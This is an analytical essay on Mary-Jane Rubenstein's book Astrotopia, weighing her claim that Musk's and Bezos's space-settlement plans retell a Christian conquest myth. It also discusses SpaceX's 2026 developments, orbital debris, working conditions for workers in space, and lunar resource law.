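# Mary-Jane Rubenstein's Astrotopia: Space Colonisation as a Secular Salvation Myth

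## The book and the two plans for space that it criticises

In *Astrotopia* (2022), Mary-Jane Rubenstein argues that Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans for settling space are a secular retelling of the Christian story that Europeans used to justify conquering the Americas. Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, wants a city on Mars. Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, wants millions of people to live in artificial habitats near Earth. Rubenstein treats both plans as versions of one vision, which she calls "astrotopia", of a perfected human future reached by colonising space.

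Rubenstein is a professor of religion and science at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. Her interest in spaceflight grew out of writing about the multiverse, the idea that ours is one universe among many. She told Steve Scarpa for *New Book Explores Corporate Space Race* (2023), a profile from her university, that she had noticed physicists asking where everything comes from and where it is going, which were questions she knew from her own field. *Astrotopia*, published by the University of Chicago Press with the subtitle *The Dangerous Religion of the Corporate Space Race*, is a short book for general readers. It criticises NewSpace, the private, investor-funded space industry led by SpaceX and Blue Origin. Boeing and Lockheed Martin worked on American space missions long before SpaceX or Blue Origin existed, but in Rubenstein's view companies now also decide what people should be doing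 in space, and why.

### Why she calls the industry religious

In her preface Rubenstein describes the NewSpace race as "a mythological project" no less than a political, economic or scientific one. A myth here is a shared story about origins, ends and purpose that guides action, whether or not it is true. In *Manifest Destiny in Space*, an interview with Nathan J. Robinson for *Current Affairs*, she argued that profits cannot keep growing on a finite planet, so investors look for land and materials elsewhere, as Europeans once did. A venture that hard and expensive needs "a big story to get people invested ideologically". Musk and Bezos supply a salvation myth, in which disaster is coming and a chosen path or leader delivers people to safety in another place. Rubenstein thinks the story can do harm even if nobody leaves, because people who believe that Earth is finished have less reason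 to look after it.

*Somewhere out there*, a 2021 dialogue between Rubenstein and Jenna Supp-Montgomerie on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and secularism, was a forerunner of the book. It compares space colonies with seasteads, floating cities beyond the reach of governments. In it, Rubenstein recalls an astronomer colleague telling her that plenty of people in the space industry are atheists. She first answered her scientific colleagues with examples: Donald Trump calling space America's "manifest destiny", Mike Pence quoting a psalm to the National Space Council, and NASA naming its missions after gods. They dismissed these as relics with no bearing on the science. She came to think that she had been looking for religion in the wrong way and should have pointed to the structure of the whole enterprise, a grand narrative that magnifies present ills and then offers a way out,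 as with sin and redemption, or Earth and Mars.

This claim is more interesting but looser. Rubenstein's own examples of the pattern include suburban lawns and skin cream, and a pattern that fits an advertisement for skin cream cannot by itself establish descent from Christianity, so that part of her case has to rest on history. She also gives different accounts of how deep the religion goes. In 2021 she described it as bound up with the structure of the industry. Two years later she spoke to Robinson of a "religious patina" on an economic project, which is a much easier position to defend. In her summary of *Astrotopia* for the Next Big Idea Club, she doubts that politicians and scientists are "actually religious in spite of themselves".

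### Musk's backup planet

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, a 2017 paper that summarises a talk he gave in Mexico, Musk wrote that people will either stay on Earth until some extinction event arrives or learn to live on more than one planet. In her summary, Rubenstein describes the billionaires' message as "a barely-disguised doomsday prophecy". But Musk wrote, "I do not have an immediate doomsday prophecy", and his argument depends only on a catastrophe coming eventually.

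The paper names no particular catastrophe. Rubenstein reports that Musk's list is an asteroid, nuclear war or hostile AI. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document a company files before it sells shares to the public, SpaceX presents settling other planets as insurance. It says that life on a single planet exposes humanity to threats nobody can predict or control, so it wants "species-level redundancy" and does not want humans to die out as the dinosaurs did. A few lines later, it describes "an age of abundance" and an "endlessly prosperous and exciting future". This language, published four years after Rubenstein's book, closely resembles a salvation myth.

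A Martian town that depended on spare parts from Earth would fail as a backup once its stores ran out. Musk therefore wants a city of a million people, the size he thinks it needs to sustain itself. Moving that many people at 100 per ship would take 10,000 flights. Earth and Mars line up for the journey only every 26 months, so he estimated that this would take about 1,000 ships and 40 to 100 years from the first departure.

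Musk chose Mars largely by elimination. Venus is hot and acidic, with high atmospheric pressure, Mercury is too close to the Sun, and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn are too far away. Our own Moon is small and airless, with fewer resources and a day that lasts 28 Earth days. Mars has a day of about 24.5 hours, ice in its soil and a carbon dioxide atmosphere that settlers could compress to grow plants. Musk also thought that warming Mars would give it thick air and liquid oceans again, a step towards terraforming, or altering a planet so that Earth life can survive on it unprotected.

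The obstacle was the price, which Musk estimated at about $10 billion a passenger using Apollo methods. He wanted to cut it 50,000-fold to $200,000, roughly the price of a median American house. He expected reusable rockets to lower it by a factor of 100 to 300. The rest of the reduction would come from refuelling in orbit, making propellant on Mars for the trip home, and burning methane, which settlers could produce there from ice and carbon dioxide.

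Robinson asked Rubenstein whether such plans are closer to giant myths than to real promises, and she agreed that they are. The record supports her on cities, since nobody has yet set foot on Mars, but contradicts her on rockets. SpaceX reports that it has flown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, and that more than 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches used a rocket that had flown before.

Rubenstein objects to the idea of Mars as a backup because an asteroid could just as easily hit Mars, and war could break out there too. But Mars could serve as a backup without being safer than Earth, as long as no single disaster destroyed both. That condition seems to hold for an asteroid. For nuclear war, it depends on the settlers staying out of the fighting. Hostile AI is a harder case, because software could reach Mars over the same radio link as the settlers' messages from home.

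### Bezos, O'Neill and the limits of Earth

Bezos does not expect the world to end. In 2018 he told Alan Boyle of the news site GeekWire that staying on Earth would not necessarily mean extinction, but would mean "stasis". Boyle interviewed him at a conference of the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but a person in a rich country uses about 11,000 once hospitals, flights and everything else are counted. If energy use keeps growing by a few per cent a year, people would have to cover the entire planet in solar cells within a few hundred years.

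Bezos called this "just arithmetic" when he unveiled a lunar lander in 2019, according to Dezeen's *Jeff Bezos unveils Blue Moon lander*, and the arithmetic is sound. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies demand by about 19 in one century and about 7,000 in three. He offered his audience a choice between "stasis and rationing" and "dynamism and growth", The Space Review reported. He would move heavy industry into orbit, where solar power is available around the clock, and keep Earth for homes and light industry. He told Boyle that the solar system has the resources for a trillion people, who would include a thousand Einsteins and a thousand Mozarts.

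Bezos took the plan from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist whose book *The High Frontier* he had read several times at school. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), O'Neill described each habitat as a pair of cylinders, each about four miles wide and sixteen long. Each cylinder turns once every two minutes, which presses the people inside against its inner wall with the force of normal gravity. Strips of land alternate with strips of window, and large mirrors outside let in sunlight and set the length of the day. Coupling the two cylinders cancels out their angular momentum, so they can keep pointing at the Sun without thrusters. The Moon and the asteroids would supply the metal.

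O'Neill began the calculations in 1969 as an exercise for first-year students. He estimated that a first colony of 10,000 people would be possible in 1988 at the earliest, and the full-size version in 2008. His hopes were humane: a decent standard of living for everybody, a cleaner Earth and perhaps fewer wars over land, all "without robbing or harming anyone".

The weak point is the premise that energy use must keep growing. Bezos argues on moral grounds that a freeze would shut out the people who do not yet have 11,000 watts each. Yet supplying eight billion people with that much power would take 88 terawatts, between four and five times what the world uses today. That is a large but one-time increase, and it would not require anything close to covering the Earth in solar cells. Only endless growth would require that, and endless growth would fill space as well. O'Neill estimated that the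 solar system could support at least 20,000 times the population of 1974, but by his own worst-case calculation the population would grow that much in a little over 500 years.

In *The Case for Mars* (1996), Robert Zubrin, the aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, argues that a civilisation without a frontier grows rigid and stops taking risks, and that the next frontier could open on Mars. He drew on the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who had argued in 1893 that the open frontier made Americans inventive and democratic. This case for settlement depends on neither catastrophe nor energy. When the National Space Society endorsed Bezos's vision, its executive vice president, Alfred Anzaldua, made a related appeal, speaking of "the human spirit" and of young people looking for something bigger than themselves. Of all the arguments for settlement, Zubrin's is the most open to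 Rubenstein's criticism, because he openly takes the American West as his model.

The advocates also disagree with one another. Bezos thinks planets are the wrong place to settle because they are too small for a growing civilisation and too hard to get back from. O'Neill called the fixation on planets a "hangup". Bezos wanted a permanent Moon base before anyone tried for Mars; otherwise, he told Boyle, there would be a parade and then "50 years of nothing", as after Apollo. Bezos also wants to leave Earth to preserve it, while Musk, by Rubenstein's account, said "Fuck Earth" when a reporter asked him about healing the planet.

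In the 2021 dialogue, Rubenstein classified Musk and Bezos using the historian of religion J. Z. Smith's distinction between utopian religions, which try to escape the order of the world, and locative religions, which try to maintain it. She considered Musk utopian, but Bezos seemed to her more locative because he wants present-day life to continue indefinitely with more room. Supp-Montgomerie replied that "utopia" fits both men, and the title *Astrotopia* suggests that Supp-Montgomerie's view prevailed.

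### SpaceX in 2026

Since then Musk's plan has moved closer to Bezos's. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon", which he thought could take less than ten years, compared with twenty or more for Mars. He said engineers can learn faster on the Moon because ships can leave for it every ten days. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* noted that this had always been true, and suggested that the reason for the change lay in artificial intelligence.

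Six days earlier SpaceX had completed its takeover of xAI, Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. It had also asked the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX expects to begin deploying them as early as 2028. In its filing it argues that AI is outgrowing the electricity supply on Earth, and that solar panels in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy for their area as panels on the ground. Musk eventually wants to build the satellites on the Moon and send them into space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher. O'Neill and his allies proposed lunar mass drivers half a century ago, and the case for orbital computing is Bezos's energy argument applied only to AI. Zubrin called the turn to the Moon "a huge mistake", partly because the Moon lacks the resources for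 a self-sustaining city.

SpaceX has also become a public company. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2018 that it could not go public until it was flying regularly to Mars. In May 2026 Echo Wang and Manya Saini of Reuters reported that SpaceX hoped to list its shares on 12 June, with Musk keeping 85.1 per cent of the votes. The shares were trading by October, when Mike Wheatley covered the company's results in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

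Musk's pay is still tied to Mars. In January the board granted him a billion more shares, and to collect them all he must raise SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the shares' potential value at $600 billion or more. The 2017 paper used the same threshold of a million people. On that paper's timetable, Musk, who turned 55 in June, would be at least 95 before he could collect. His existing stake, worth about $700 billion at the valuation Fortune expected for the listing, does not depend on Mars.

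SpaceX's accounts are better evidence of its priorities than the pay deal. In the first quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on its space division. The space division spent another $0.9 billion on research for Starship, the rocket SpaceX is building for Mars. This fits Rubenstein's claim that a grand story draws people into an economic project. Musk would answer that profitable businesses pay for Mars, as he has said of Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. Starlink is profitable, but the AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, so for now AI competes with Mars for funds.

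### Reception

Margaret Harris in *Physics World* and Steven Poole in the *Wall Street Journal* praised *Astrotopia*, as did reviewers in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* and *Reading Religion*. The historian Roger D. Launius, in *Science*, found its criticisms of the private-sector space lobby "on point". The publisher chose these reviews for its own page, so they don't show how the book was received overall. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative American magazine, was hostile, and so was the National Space Society, which had given Bezos its O'Neill award in 2018. The book reached a new audience on 1 April 2026, when NASA launched the Artemis II crew towards the Moon and Vox republished Sigal Samuel's 2023 interview with Rubenstein, *Humanity's return to the moon is a deeply religious mission* (2026).

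## The argument that space colonisation repeats a Christian story of conquest

In her interview with Samuel (2023), Rubenstein said that the corporate space race extends the Cold War race to the Moon, which itself extended the colonial project that settled the Americas. She said religious language and authorities backed that project "at every major turn". If this history is right, rocket companies inherited their resemblance to prophets, and it matters less that the same pattern also fits an advertisement for skin cream.

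### From Canaan to the American West

The story starts in Genesis, where God promises Abram's descendants a land in which ten other peoples already live. In later books he orders the Israelites to kill the inhabitants, so that nobody can tempt them into idolatry. In announcing a lecture by Rubenstein, the College of the Holy Cross (2023) described the whole NewSpace myth as grounded in this promise. She told Robinson that the conquest of Canaan probably never happened, and that the Israelites seem to have settled there much as anybody else would. Most archaeologists agree. She is interested in how the story later gave Christians a scriptural model for taking inhabited land and treating the removal of its people as a duty.

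Pope Alexander VI supplied the authority for conquest in May 1493, two months after Columbus came home, when he issued the decree *Inter caetera*. In the translation in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Inter caetera*, he hoped that "barbarous nations be overthrown and brought to the faith". In a clause quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *AD 1493*, he did "give, grant, and assign" the newly found islands to the rulers of Castile for ever, claiming a power that came from God through St Peter.

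Rubenstein doubts that Pope Alexander meant the pious part of the decree. She told Chasing Leviathan, a philosophy podcast, that he and the Spanish queen wanted gold, spices and land, and didn't care about converting anyone. In her account, ordinary people had doubts about taking what belonged to others, and a grant from God could quiet those doubts. The circumstances of the decree partly support her, because Spain needed it to hold off a Christian rival at least as much as to save souls. According to the Doctrine of Discovery Project, an educational website, the Spanish crown feared that Portugal, then better placed to explore westwards, would get there first, and Alexander's grant covered only lands that no Christian prince ruled.

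From 1513 Spanish commanders also carried the *Requerimiento*, a statement they read aloud to Indigenous people, often in a language the listeners did not know. In it, the Spanish crown announced that it had been given their land by the pope, demanded that they submit, and warned that they would be to blame for any deaths that followed if they refused. Rubenstein uses the document to show that conquest had a ritual, in which someone read out a text with religious authority and then put a cross or a flag in the ground.

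Protestants in North America told the conquest story without relying on a pope. Michael York's *Mary-Jane Rubenstein, Astrotopia* (2024), a journal review, quotes the book on settlers who called themselves "God's New Israel" (p. 70). They held that Indigenous nations had let the land go to waste, although God had told Adam to till it (p. 66). They considered unimproved land *terra nullius*, no one's land, which belonged to whoever would improve it. In the nineteenth century this became manifest destiny, the belief that the United States was meant, often by God, to expand across the continent. The religious claim to land now belonged to a nation rather than a church, and it extended as the frontier moved. Rubenstein stresses the word "manifest". Israel's destiny was always in some doubt, but Americans took their success as proof of God's plan.

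York adds that Rubenstein counts Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson among those who used the Exodus story to support westward expansion. This claim needs some care because the national seal Franklin proposed in 1776 showed Moses at the Red Sea, a scene about escaping a tyrant that doesn't involve the Canaanites.

The best evidence in this part of the history is *Johnson v. McIntosh* (1823), in which the US Supreme Court made the Doctrine of Discovery part of American property law. The doctrine, rooted in papal decrees such as Alexander's, held that Christian powers could claim lands held by non-Christians. USET, an association of tribal nations, recounts in *Doctrine of Discovery* (2024) that American Indians kept only a right of occupancy, which the government could end. The court no longer needed the pope's authority to enforce the rule, so a religious claim can survive in secular form.

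### Von Braun and Apollo

The link between the American West and rockets is Wernher von Braun, who built missiles for Nazi Germany and later designed the Saturn V that took Apollo to the Moon. In Nautilus' *The Race to Colonize Mars Perpetuates a Dangerous Religion*, Rubenstein says that Americans had called California and then Hawaii the final frontier, and that in 1953 von Braun began to describe space as the last frontier, and an infinite one. He had become a born-again Christian in the United States. By her account, he thought Americans should conquer space for Christ as well as their country, and preach to any extraterrestrials they met.

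Newell (2022), in *The False Messiahs of Space Exploration*, a warm review of *Astrotopia*, portrays Wernher von Braun more kindly. She describes his 1949 plan for Mars as a scientific expedition without imperial aims. At a prayer breakfast three months before Apollo 11, he warned that science cannot tell people whether to use its power for good or evil, and urged them to "pray that we may be on God's side". Rubenstein could reply that many conquerors have prayed sincerely. She could also cite "Crossing the Last Frontier", his 1952 article for *Collier's* magazine, which proposed a space station that could also serve as a platform for atomic bombs. Even the July 1969 speech that Newell quotes in his favour refers to "the ultimate destiny of man". The frontier language is well documented, but the argument is weaker on the missionary motive, because by Newell's account he converted in secret,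 and a secret faith can't have done much to win over the public.

Rubenstein treats religion as a combination of myth and ritual, and she finds both in the Apollo programme. On Christmas Eve 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon, and in July 1969 the crew of Apollo 11 planted an American flag there. She writes that Europeans had claimed the Americas with a sacred text and a cross or flag, and that the Apollo missions "claimed the Moon" in the same way (p. 81). She reads the Genesis broadcast as an answer to Soviet propaganda that Yuri Gagarin had been to the heavens and found no God. NASA had a committee on symbolic activities for the landing, and Rubenstein told Nautilus that people at NASA discussed a United Nations flag until Congress insisted on an American one.

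But the parallel is less exact than she makes it. One crew read from Genesis, and another planted the flag seven months later. The United States had also signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bars nations from claiming the Moon, and The Space Review's *Reviews: Spaceflight skeptics* objected that planting a flag was not an act of appropriation. Rubenstein conceded to Nautilus that the astronauts "were not claiming the moon" but were showing that America had got there first, which is a much weaker claim than the one in her book. She also told Nautilus that Genesis suited the mission because both rest on the idea that humans matter most, but the crew read only the first ten verses, and humans do not appear until verse 26.

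The latest examples are the plainest. Mike Pence quoted a psalm as vice president in 2019, and Donald Trump spoke of "manifest destiny" the following year. Rubenstein thinks such lines stir even listeners who could not name the psalm, but she told Chasing Leviathan that they are "not that interesting", because private companies now hold the power. The examples show that American politicians still use the Christian story of conquest, but they are not evidence about SpaceX.

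### How theology became an assumption

Musk and Bezos don't cite scripture, so Rubenstein has to explain how a religious idea can guide people who don't hold the religion. She starts from the historian Lynn White Jr., who argued in the journal *Science* in 1967 that Christianity lay at the root of the ecological crisis. White blamed two teachings: that God made only humans in his image and gave them dominion over everything else, and that matter is not alive, so no spirits live in trees or rivers. People who think a river is alive have to ask its permission before they dam it, and Christianity removed that obligation.

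White explains where the two ideas came from, and Rubenstein uses Nietzsche to explain how they outlasted Christian belief. Nietzsche thought that Christianity had taught people to look for a single truth beyond the world of the senses, and that scientists kept looking for it after they gave up God. On this view, scientists are the modern priesthood. Rubenstein writes that the old teachings "masquerade as secular, universal, and therefore unchangeable, principles" (p. 40, quoted in Claire Rostov's 2024 review for Reading Religion). So an engineer who says that we may mine the Moon because nothing is there takes this for plain fact.

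Rubenstein does not call the scientific view false, but she told Nautilus that it is "not universally true", since Inuit people, for example, say that their relatives live on the Moon and that shamans visit them. This conflates the claim that nothing lives on the Moon with the claim that people may do as they like with a lifeless place. Instruments can establish whether the first claim is true, and an Indian or Chinese probe will give the same answer as an American one, but they cannot establish the second. Her argument works against anyone who infers the second claim from the first without noticing, but it gives no reason to doubt the first.

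White's history is also less secure than Rubenstein's argument needs. In *Mary-Jane Rubenstein, Astrotopia* (2024), a more critical review, Konrad Szocik objects that she skips decades of dispute over White's thesis. Greek atomists described matter as lifeless particles centuries before Christianity. Harris strongly supports Rubenstein in *Towering egos and careening space junk*, but points out that Polynesian settlers' pigs, dogs and chickens devastated Pacific atolls, and that Norse sheep ruined Iceland's thin soils. These cases show that people can ruin new land without the Bible's influence, since the Polynesians had never heard of Genesis and most of Iceland's first settlers were pagans.

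In the Washington Examiner article *A smear of Christianity, capitalism, and the colonization of space*, the space policy writer Mark Whittington defends Christianity itself. He takes Rubenstein to say that Christianity condemns people to suffer now in the hope of heaven, and he answers that Mercy Ships, Catholic Charities and Samaritan's Purse relieve suffering in this life. His examples are fair, but Rubenstein criticises what she calls imperial Christianity, meaning Christianity allied with European states and commerce. Her book describes most Christian communities today as committed to caring for the environment (p. 38), and in 2023 she welcomed the Vatican's repudiation of the Doctrine of Discovery.

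Rubenstein goes further in "Planet B", an episode of the University of Virginia podcast *Sacred & Profane*, where she calls the dominion reading of Genesis "a terrible interpretation". Her host Martien Halvorson-Taylor, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, explained that many of these passages came from Jews in exile. Their Babylonian captors taught that the gods had made humans to do drudge work for them, and the phrase "made in the image of God" answered that teaching. Rubenstein agreed and said that texts by oppressed people do damage once their oppressors adopt them.

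### How well the story fits Musk and Bezos

The salvation story has four parts: a coming doom, a prophet who sees it, a promised land, and a chosen remnant who get there. Musk fits it fairly well. He warns of extinction, has the rockets, and names Mars as the destination, where his million settlers would carry on the species if everybody else died. He has also compared his transport system to the transcontinental railroad, which ties his project to the American frontier.

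Mars is an odd promised land. It is closer to the wilderness that the Puritans expected to tame than to Canaan, which flowed with milk and honey. As Newell notes, Musk tells would-be settlers that there is "a good chance you'll die". The doom Musk describes also has no date and is nobody's fault, whereas a biblical prophet usually explains what the people did to deserve theirs.

Bezos's plan fits the conquest story less well. The doom he warns of is only stagnation, and he has no chosen remnant, since he wants most of humanity to leave. He wants people to move out partly so that Earth can recover, which was not why the Israelites left Egypt. His habitats would not be anybody's land either, because engineers would have to build them. The part of his plan that still resembles conquest is the mining of the Moon and the asteroids for materials, and the reasons for it are more economic than biblical.

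Rubenstein admits some of this. She told Chasing Leviathan that the billionaires' framing is "implicitly Christian", and joked that on reaching Mars Musk would play the *Star Wars* soundtrack instead of reciting Genesis. The host, PJ Wehry, had just said that almost every myth offers some version of damnation and salvation, and she did not really answer him. If he is right, the four-part pattern can't show that the plans derive from Christianity in particular. The frontier is better evidence for her argument, because Musk, in his railroad comparison, and Robert Zubrin, in his use of Frederick Jackson Turner, both take the American West as their model. That firmly links the plans to manifest destiny, and the further link to Canaan depends on how religious manifest destiny was.

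### What a religious origin would prove

Even if plans for space colonisation do descend from a Christian story of conquest, it doesn't follow that anyone should oppose them. The civil rights movement drew on Exodus and is no worse for it. Enslaved Americans had sung about Moses, and Martin Luther King told a Memphis audience the night before his death that he had seen the promised land.

Rubenstein's case does not depend on the religious origins of these plans. When Nautilus asked what troubled her most about Musk leading the charge to Mars, she replied that the corporate race is dangerous "whether or not it's a religion", because it is so unregulated. She wants better stories rather than an end to religion, which she thinks is impossible. The history can still prevent anyone from presenting the plans as neutral good sense, because if the right to take empty land is an inherited belief,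 its defenders have to argue for it.

That is a reasonable demand, but it makes her religious argument a preliminary to her legal one, which she overstates. She told Nautilus that "nothing" regulates how transnational corporations operate in space. Rules do exist, though critics can fairly call them weak. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities, and Dale Skran, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society, notes that Musk spent years seeking permission to launch Starship from Texas. Whittington points to the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space and using its resources.

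### Belief or cover

In her summary of *Astrotopia*, Rubenstein writes that billionaires "cloud their fiscal motivations with ideological fog machines", which makes the myth a cover for profit. Szocik grants that politicians, astronauts and businessmen use religious language, but asks whether this means that religion inspires them.

Rubenstein could reply, from her account of the fifteenth century, that a speaker's sincerity hardly matters because the myth acts on the audience. The pope's decree had its effect even if he wanted gold. This reply is coherent, but she would then need evidence that the public or investors back these companies because of the story. The interviews and reviews offer little, and Starlink's customers pay the company because they want broadband.

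The fog-machine phrase is probably also unfair to the two men. Bezos was reading O'Neill at school, long before he had a fortune to justify, and Musk put his own money into SpaceX while expecting it to fail. Rubenstein partly accepts this, telling Chasing Leviathan that stories clearly lie behind the science in this field and giving Bezos's love of *Star Trek* as her example. But a founder can believe in space colonisation and still profit from it, and sincere belief may make him harder to restrain than cynicism would.

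She also overstates the rush for profit. She writes that "prospectors" put nearly $4 billion into commercial space in 2017, almost half of all private investment "in all industries" over five years. The Space Review points out that her source counted only investment in commercial space, and very little of the money went to mining.

### Other comparisons

Skran calls the connection with the slave trade and the dispossession of Native Americans "rather dubious". He prefers to compare space colonisation to the migration out of Africa, when small groups of early humans spread to Australia, the Americas and Europe. Many of those lands had no people in them, and neither does space, which is the obvious difficulty for Rubenstein's comparison. She could reply that those migrants had no shareholders and no doctrine that gave them title to land they had never seen. The migration was not harmless either,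 since many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived, although researchers still argue about how much hunting was to blame. Harris's Norse and Polynesian cases seem closer than either comparison, since they involve organised voyages to islands without people. They support Rubenstein's fear of ecological damage but not her claim about Christianity.

Skran also objects that Rubenstein reduces the space movement to Musk and Zubrin on one side, and Bezos, O'Neill and the policy expert Scott Pace on the other. He says she leaves out women such as Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, to make the movement look like a boys' club. Rubenstein could answer that her subject is the corporate race, and that these men funded it or supplied its ideas. That would be enough for a book about Musk and Bezos, but a claim about why people in general want to settle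 space would need a wider sample. Skran also accused her of exaggerating the power of NewSpace capitalists, whose steps he then called "timid and faltering". That description no longer fits SpaceX in 2026.

Rostov, who admires the book, raises a harder problem in passing. The book concentrates on the United States, and she wonders about religion and space in countries without a biblical heritage. Rubenstein did not set out to cover these countries, but they bear on her explanation. The Soviet Union, the first country to reach orbit, was officially atheist, and China, whose founding story does not draw on the conquest of Canaan, plans a base on the Moon. Rubenstein could reply that rival states copy one another, or that they have their own myths. China, for example, named its lunar probes after the Moon goddess Chang'e. If states copy one another, the Christian story could still be the original,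 though the Soviet Union launched Sputnik before there was an American satellite to copy. If they have their own myths, Christianity would explain how Americans justify going into space, but something more general, such as rivalry between states or the search for resources, would have to explain why anyone goes.

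## Whether lifeless worlds can be wronged, and how else to explore them

Nobody lives on the Moon or, as far as anyone knows, on Mars, so settlers there would have nobody to kill, convert or drive out. Rubenstein (2021), in *The New Corporate Space Race*, quotes two supporters of settlement on this point. Zubrin says people can create something new on Mars "with clean hands". The astrobiologist David Grinspoon hopes to satisfy the urge to explore "without trampling on others", and concludes that Mars belongs to us if "we" means life.

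Rubenstein gives at least five reasons why exploiting lifeless worlds could be wrong, and they rest on very different premises. Harm to workers, harm to everyone who uses orbit or the night sky, and the seizure of something held in common are all wrongs to people, and an atheist can object to them. Disrespect to peoples such as the Bawaka of northern Australia, who believe that their ancestors live in the sky, matters if other people's beliefs count for something. Only her suggestion that the Moon or Mars could be wronged in its own right requires readers to change how they think about rocks.

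### Workers who need their employer's air

Mining has a bad labour record on Earth, and Rubenstein asked Robinson what it would be like in a place where workers depended on their employers for air and water. How much this matters depends on who does the work in space. Bezos predicted in October 2025 that millions of people would live in space within a couple of decades, mostly because they wanted to, while robots did the work. Will Bruey, who founded the space manufacturing company Varda, thinks that within 15 to 20 years companies will find it cheaper to send up a "working-class human" for a month than to design better machines, according to *Who gets to inherit the stars?*, a TechCrunch interview with Rubenstein from January 2026.

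The cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, who co-wrote a book on space settlement, told Luisa Rodriguez of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that early settlements might resemble company towns, mostly in bad ways. A miner in West Virginia could at least leave by train. This danger to workers is Rubenstein's most secure answer, but it supports labour law in space rather than staying on Earth. Ships' crews also depend on their employers to stay alive, but inspectors can board a ship when it docks, whereas they would need about six months to reach Mars.

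SpaceX has shown little interest in being inspected. Rubenstein told Nautilus in 2023 that Starlink's customers agree in the small print to recognise Mars as a "free planet" that no government on Earth may regulate. She calls this a declaration of sovereignty. The clause has almost no legal force, because a broadband contract cannot release the United States from its duty under the Outer Space Treaty to supervise its companies, but it is fair evidence that SpaceX would like Mars to be free of government regulation.

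### Crowded orbits and a brighter night sky

More than 40,000 trackable objects now circle Earth at about 17,000 miles an hour. More than 16,000 of them are working satellites, and about two-thirds of those belong to Starlink. A collision could start a chain reaction, known as the Kessler effect, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions until parts of orbit become unusable.

Skran accuses Rubenstein of blaming debris on rogue capitalists, when most of the danger comes from anti-satellite weapons tests and from satellites and rocket stages that governments left in orbit. He has a good point about existing debris. But SpaceX now owns most of the satellites that could collide with it, and wants to launch a million data-centre satellites, about sixty times the number of satellites working today. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and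 the Federal Communications Commission licenses satellites, but neither has authority over Chinese operators. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) points out that there is no global system for managing orbital traffic.

Rubenstein finds the most hope in space debris. Harris quotes her asking whether it could "actually be our salvation", since it might convince companies and governments that space is a commons after all. She made the same case to TechCrunch in 2026, saying that the US and Chinese governments and the space industry all want to keep orbit usable. That shared interest may not be enough, because each operator gains from its own satellites while everyone shares the risk of a collision. Rubenstein also wants tighter rules on rocket exhaust and on debris that burns up on re-entry, because scientists are only beginning to learn how these affect the ozone layer.

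Satellites also spoil the view of the night sky. Astronomers expect some in low orbit to become its brightest objects after the Moon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Astronomers Fear Destructive Light Pollution From FCC’s ‘Single Network Future’*. An expert in New Humanist's *How can we protect space so that it benefits all of humanity?* says this also affects the navigators of Oceania, who cross thousands of miles of ocean by the stars, wind and currents. These losses have to be weighed against fast internet in places that never had it, but the people who bear them did not choose that trade.

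### Who owns what a miner digs up

The legal dispute comes from two articles of the Outer Space Treaty. Article I leaves space "free for exploration and use by all States". Article II rules out "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. So a country may use the Moon but not appropriate it, and the treaty does not settle whether a company that digs up ice and sells it is using the Moon or appropriating it.

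In the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, Congress allowed Americans to own and sell resources they recover in space, but denied that it was claiming any celestial body. NASA then set out to create a precedent by offering to buy lunar soil for as little as $1. Rubenstein (2023), in *Who owns the heavens?*, an extract from *Astrotopia*, summarises the plan by saying that "buying lunar resources will demonstrate that it's possible to buy lunar resources". She reports that in September 2021 NASA paid Lunar Outpost a deposit of 10 cents, with the other 90 cents due once the company had gathered the soil and put it down somewhere else on the Moon.

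The tactic makes legal sense because, where a treaty is vague, lawyers look at what governments have done under it and what other governments have tolerated. Lunar Outpost's first attempt failed in March 2025, when the lander carrying its rover tipped over.

Rubenstein told TechCrunch that the 2015 law is like saying you can't own a house "but you can have the floorboards and the beams", since the Moon is nothing apart from its material. Defenders of the law usually reply that nobody owns the high seas, yet a crew owns the fish it catches. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon, and this did not amount to a claim on the Moon.

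Her better arguments are about exclusion. Fish breed, but once one country has taken a deposit of helium-3, a rare gas that the company Interlune hopes to mine, no other country can have it. A mine also needs protecting, and she told Robinson that if the United States keeps China away from one, it has in effect claimed the ground. The treaty probably allows companies to scoop up ordinary soil, which is plentiful on the Moon, but fencing off one of the few good ice deposits near the Moon's poles would be much harder to justify.

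Whittington, in the Washington Examiner, cites the Artemis Accords as the answer to Rubenstein's fear of fights over resources. The Accords had 60 signatories by January 2026, but not Russia or China, the most likely parties to such a fight. They also adopt the American view that extraction is not in itself national appropriation, and they allow "safety zones" around operations, which could amount to the exclusion Rubenstein predicts. Russia had told a UN committee in 2016 that the American law violated international law, and Belgium had warned of global economic imbalances.

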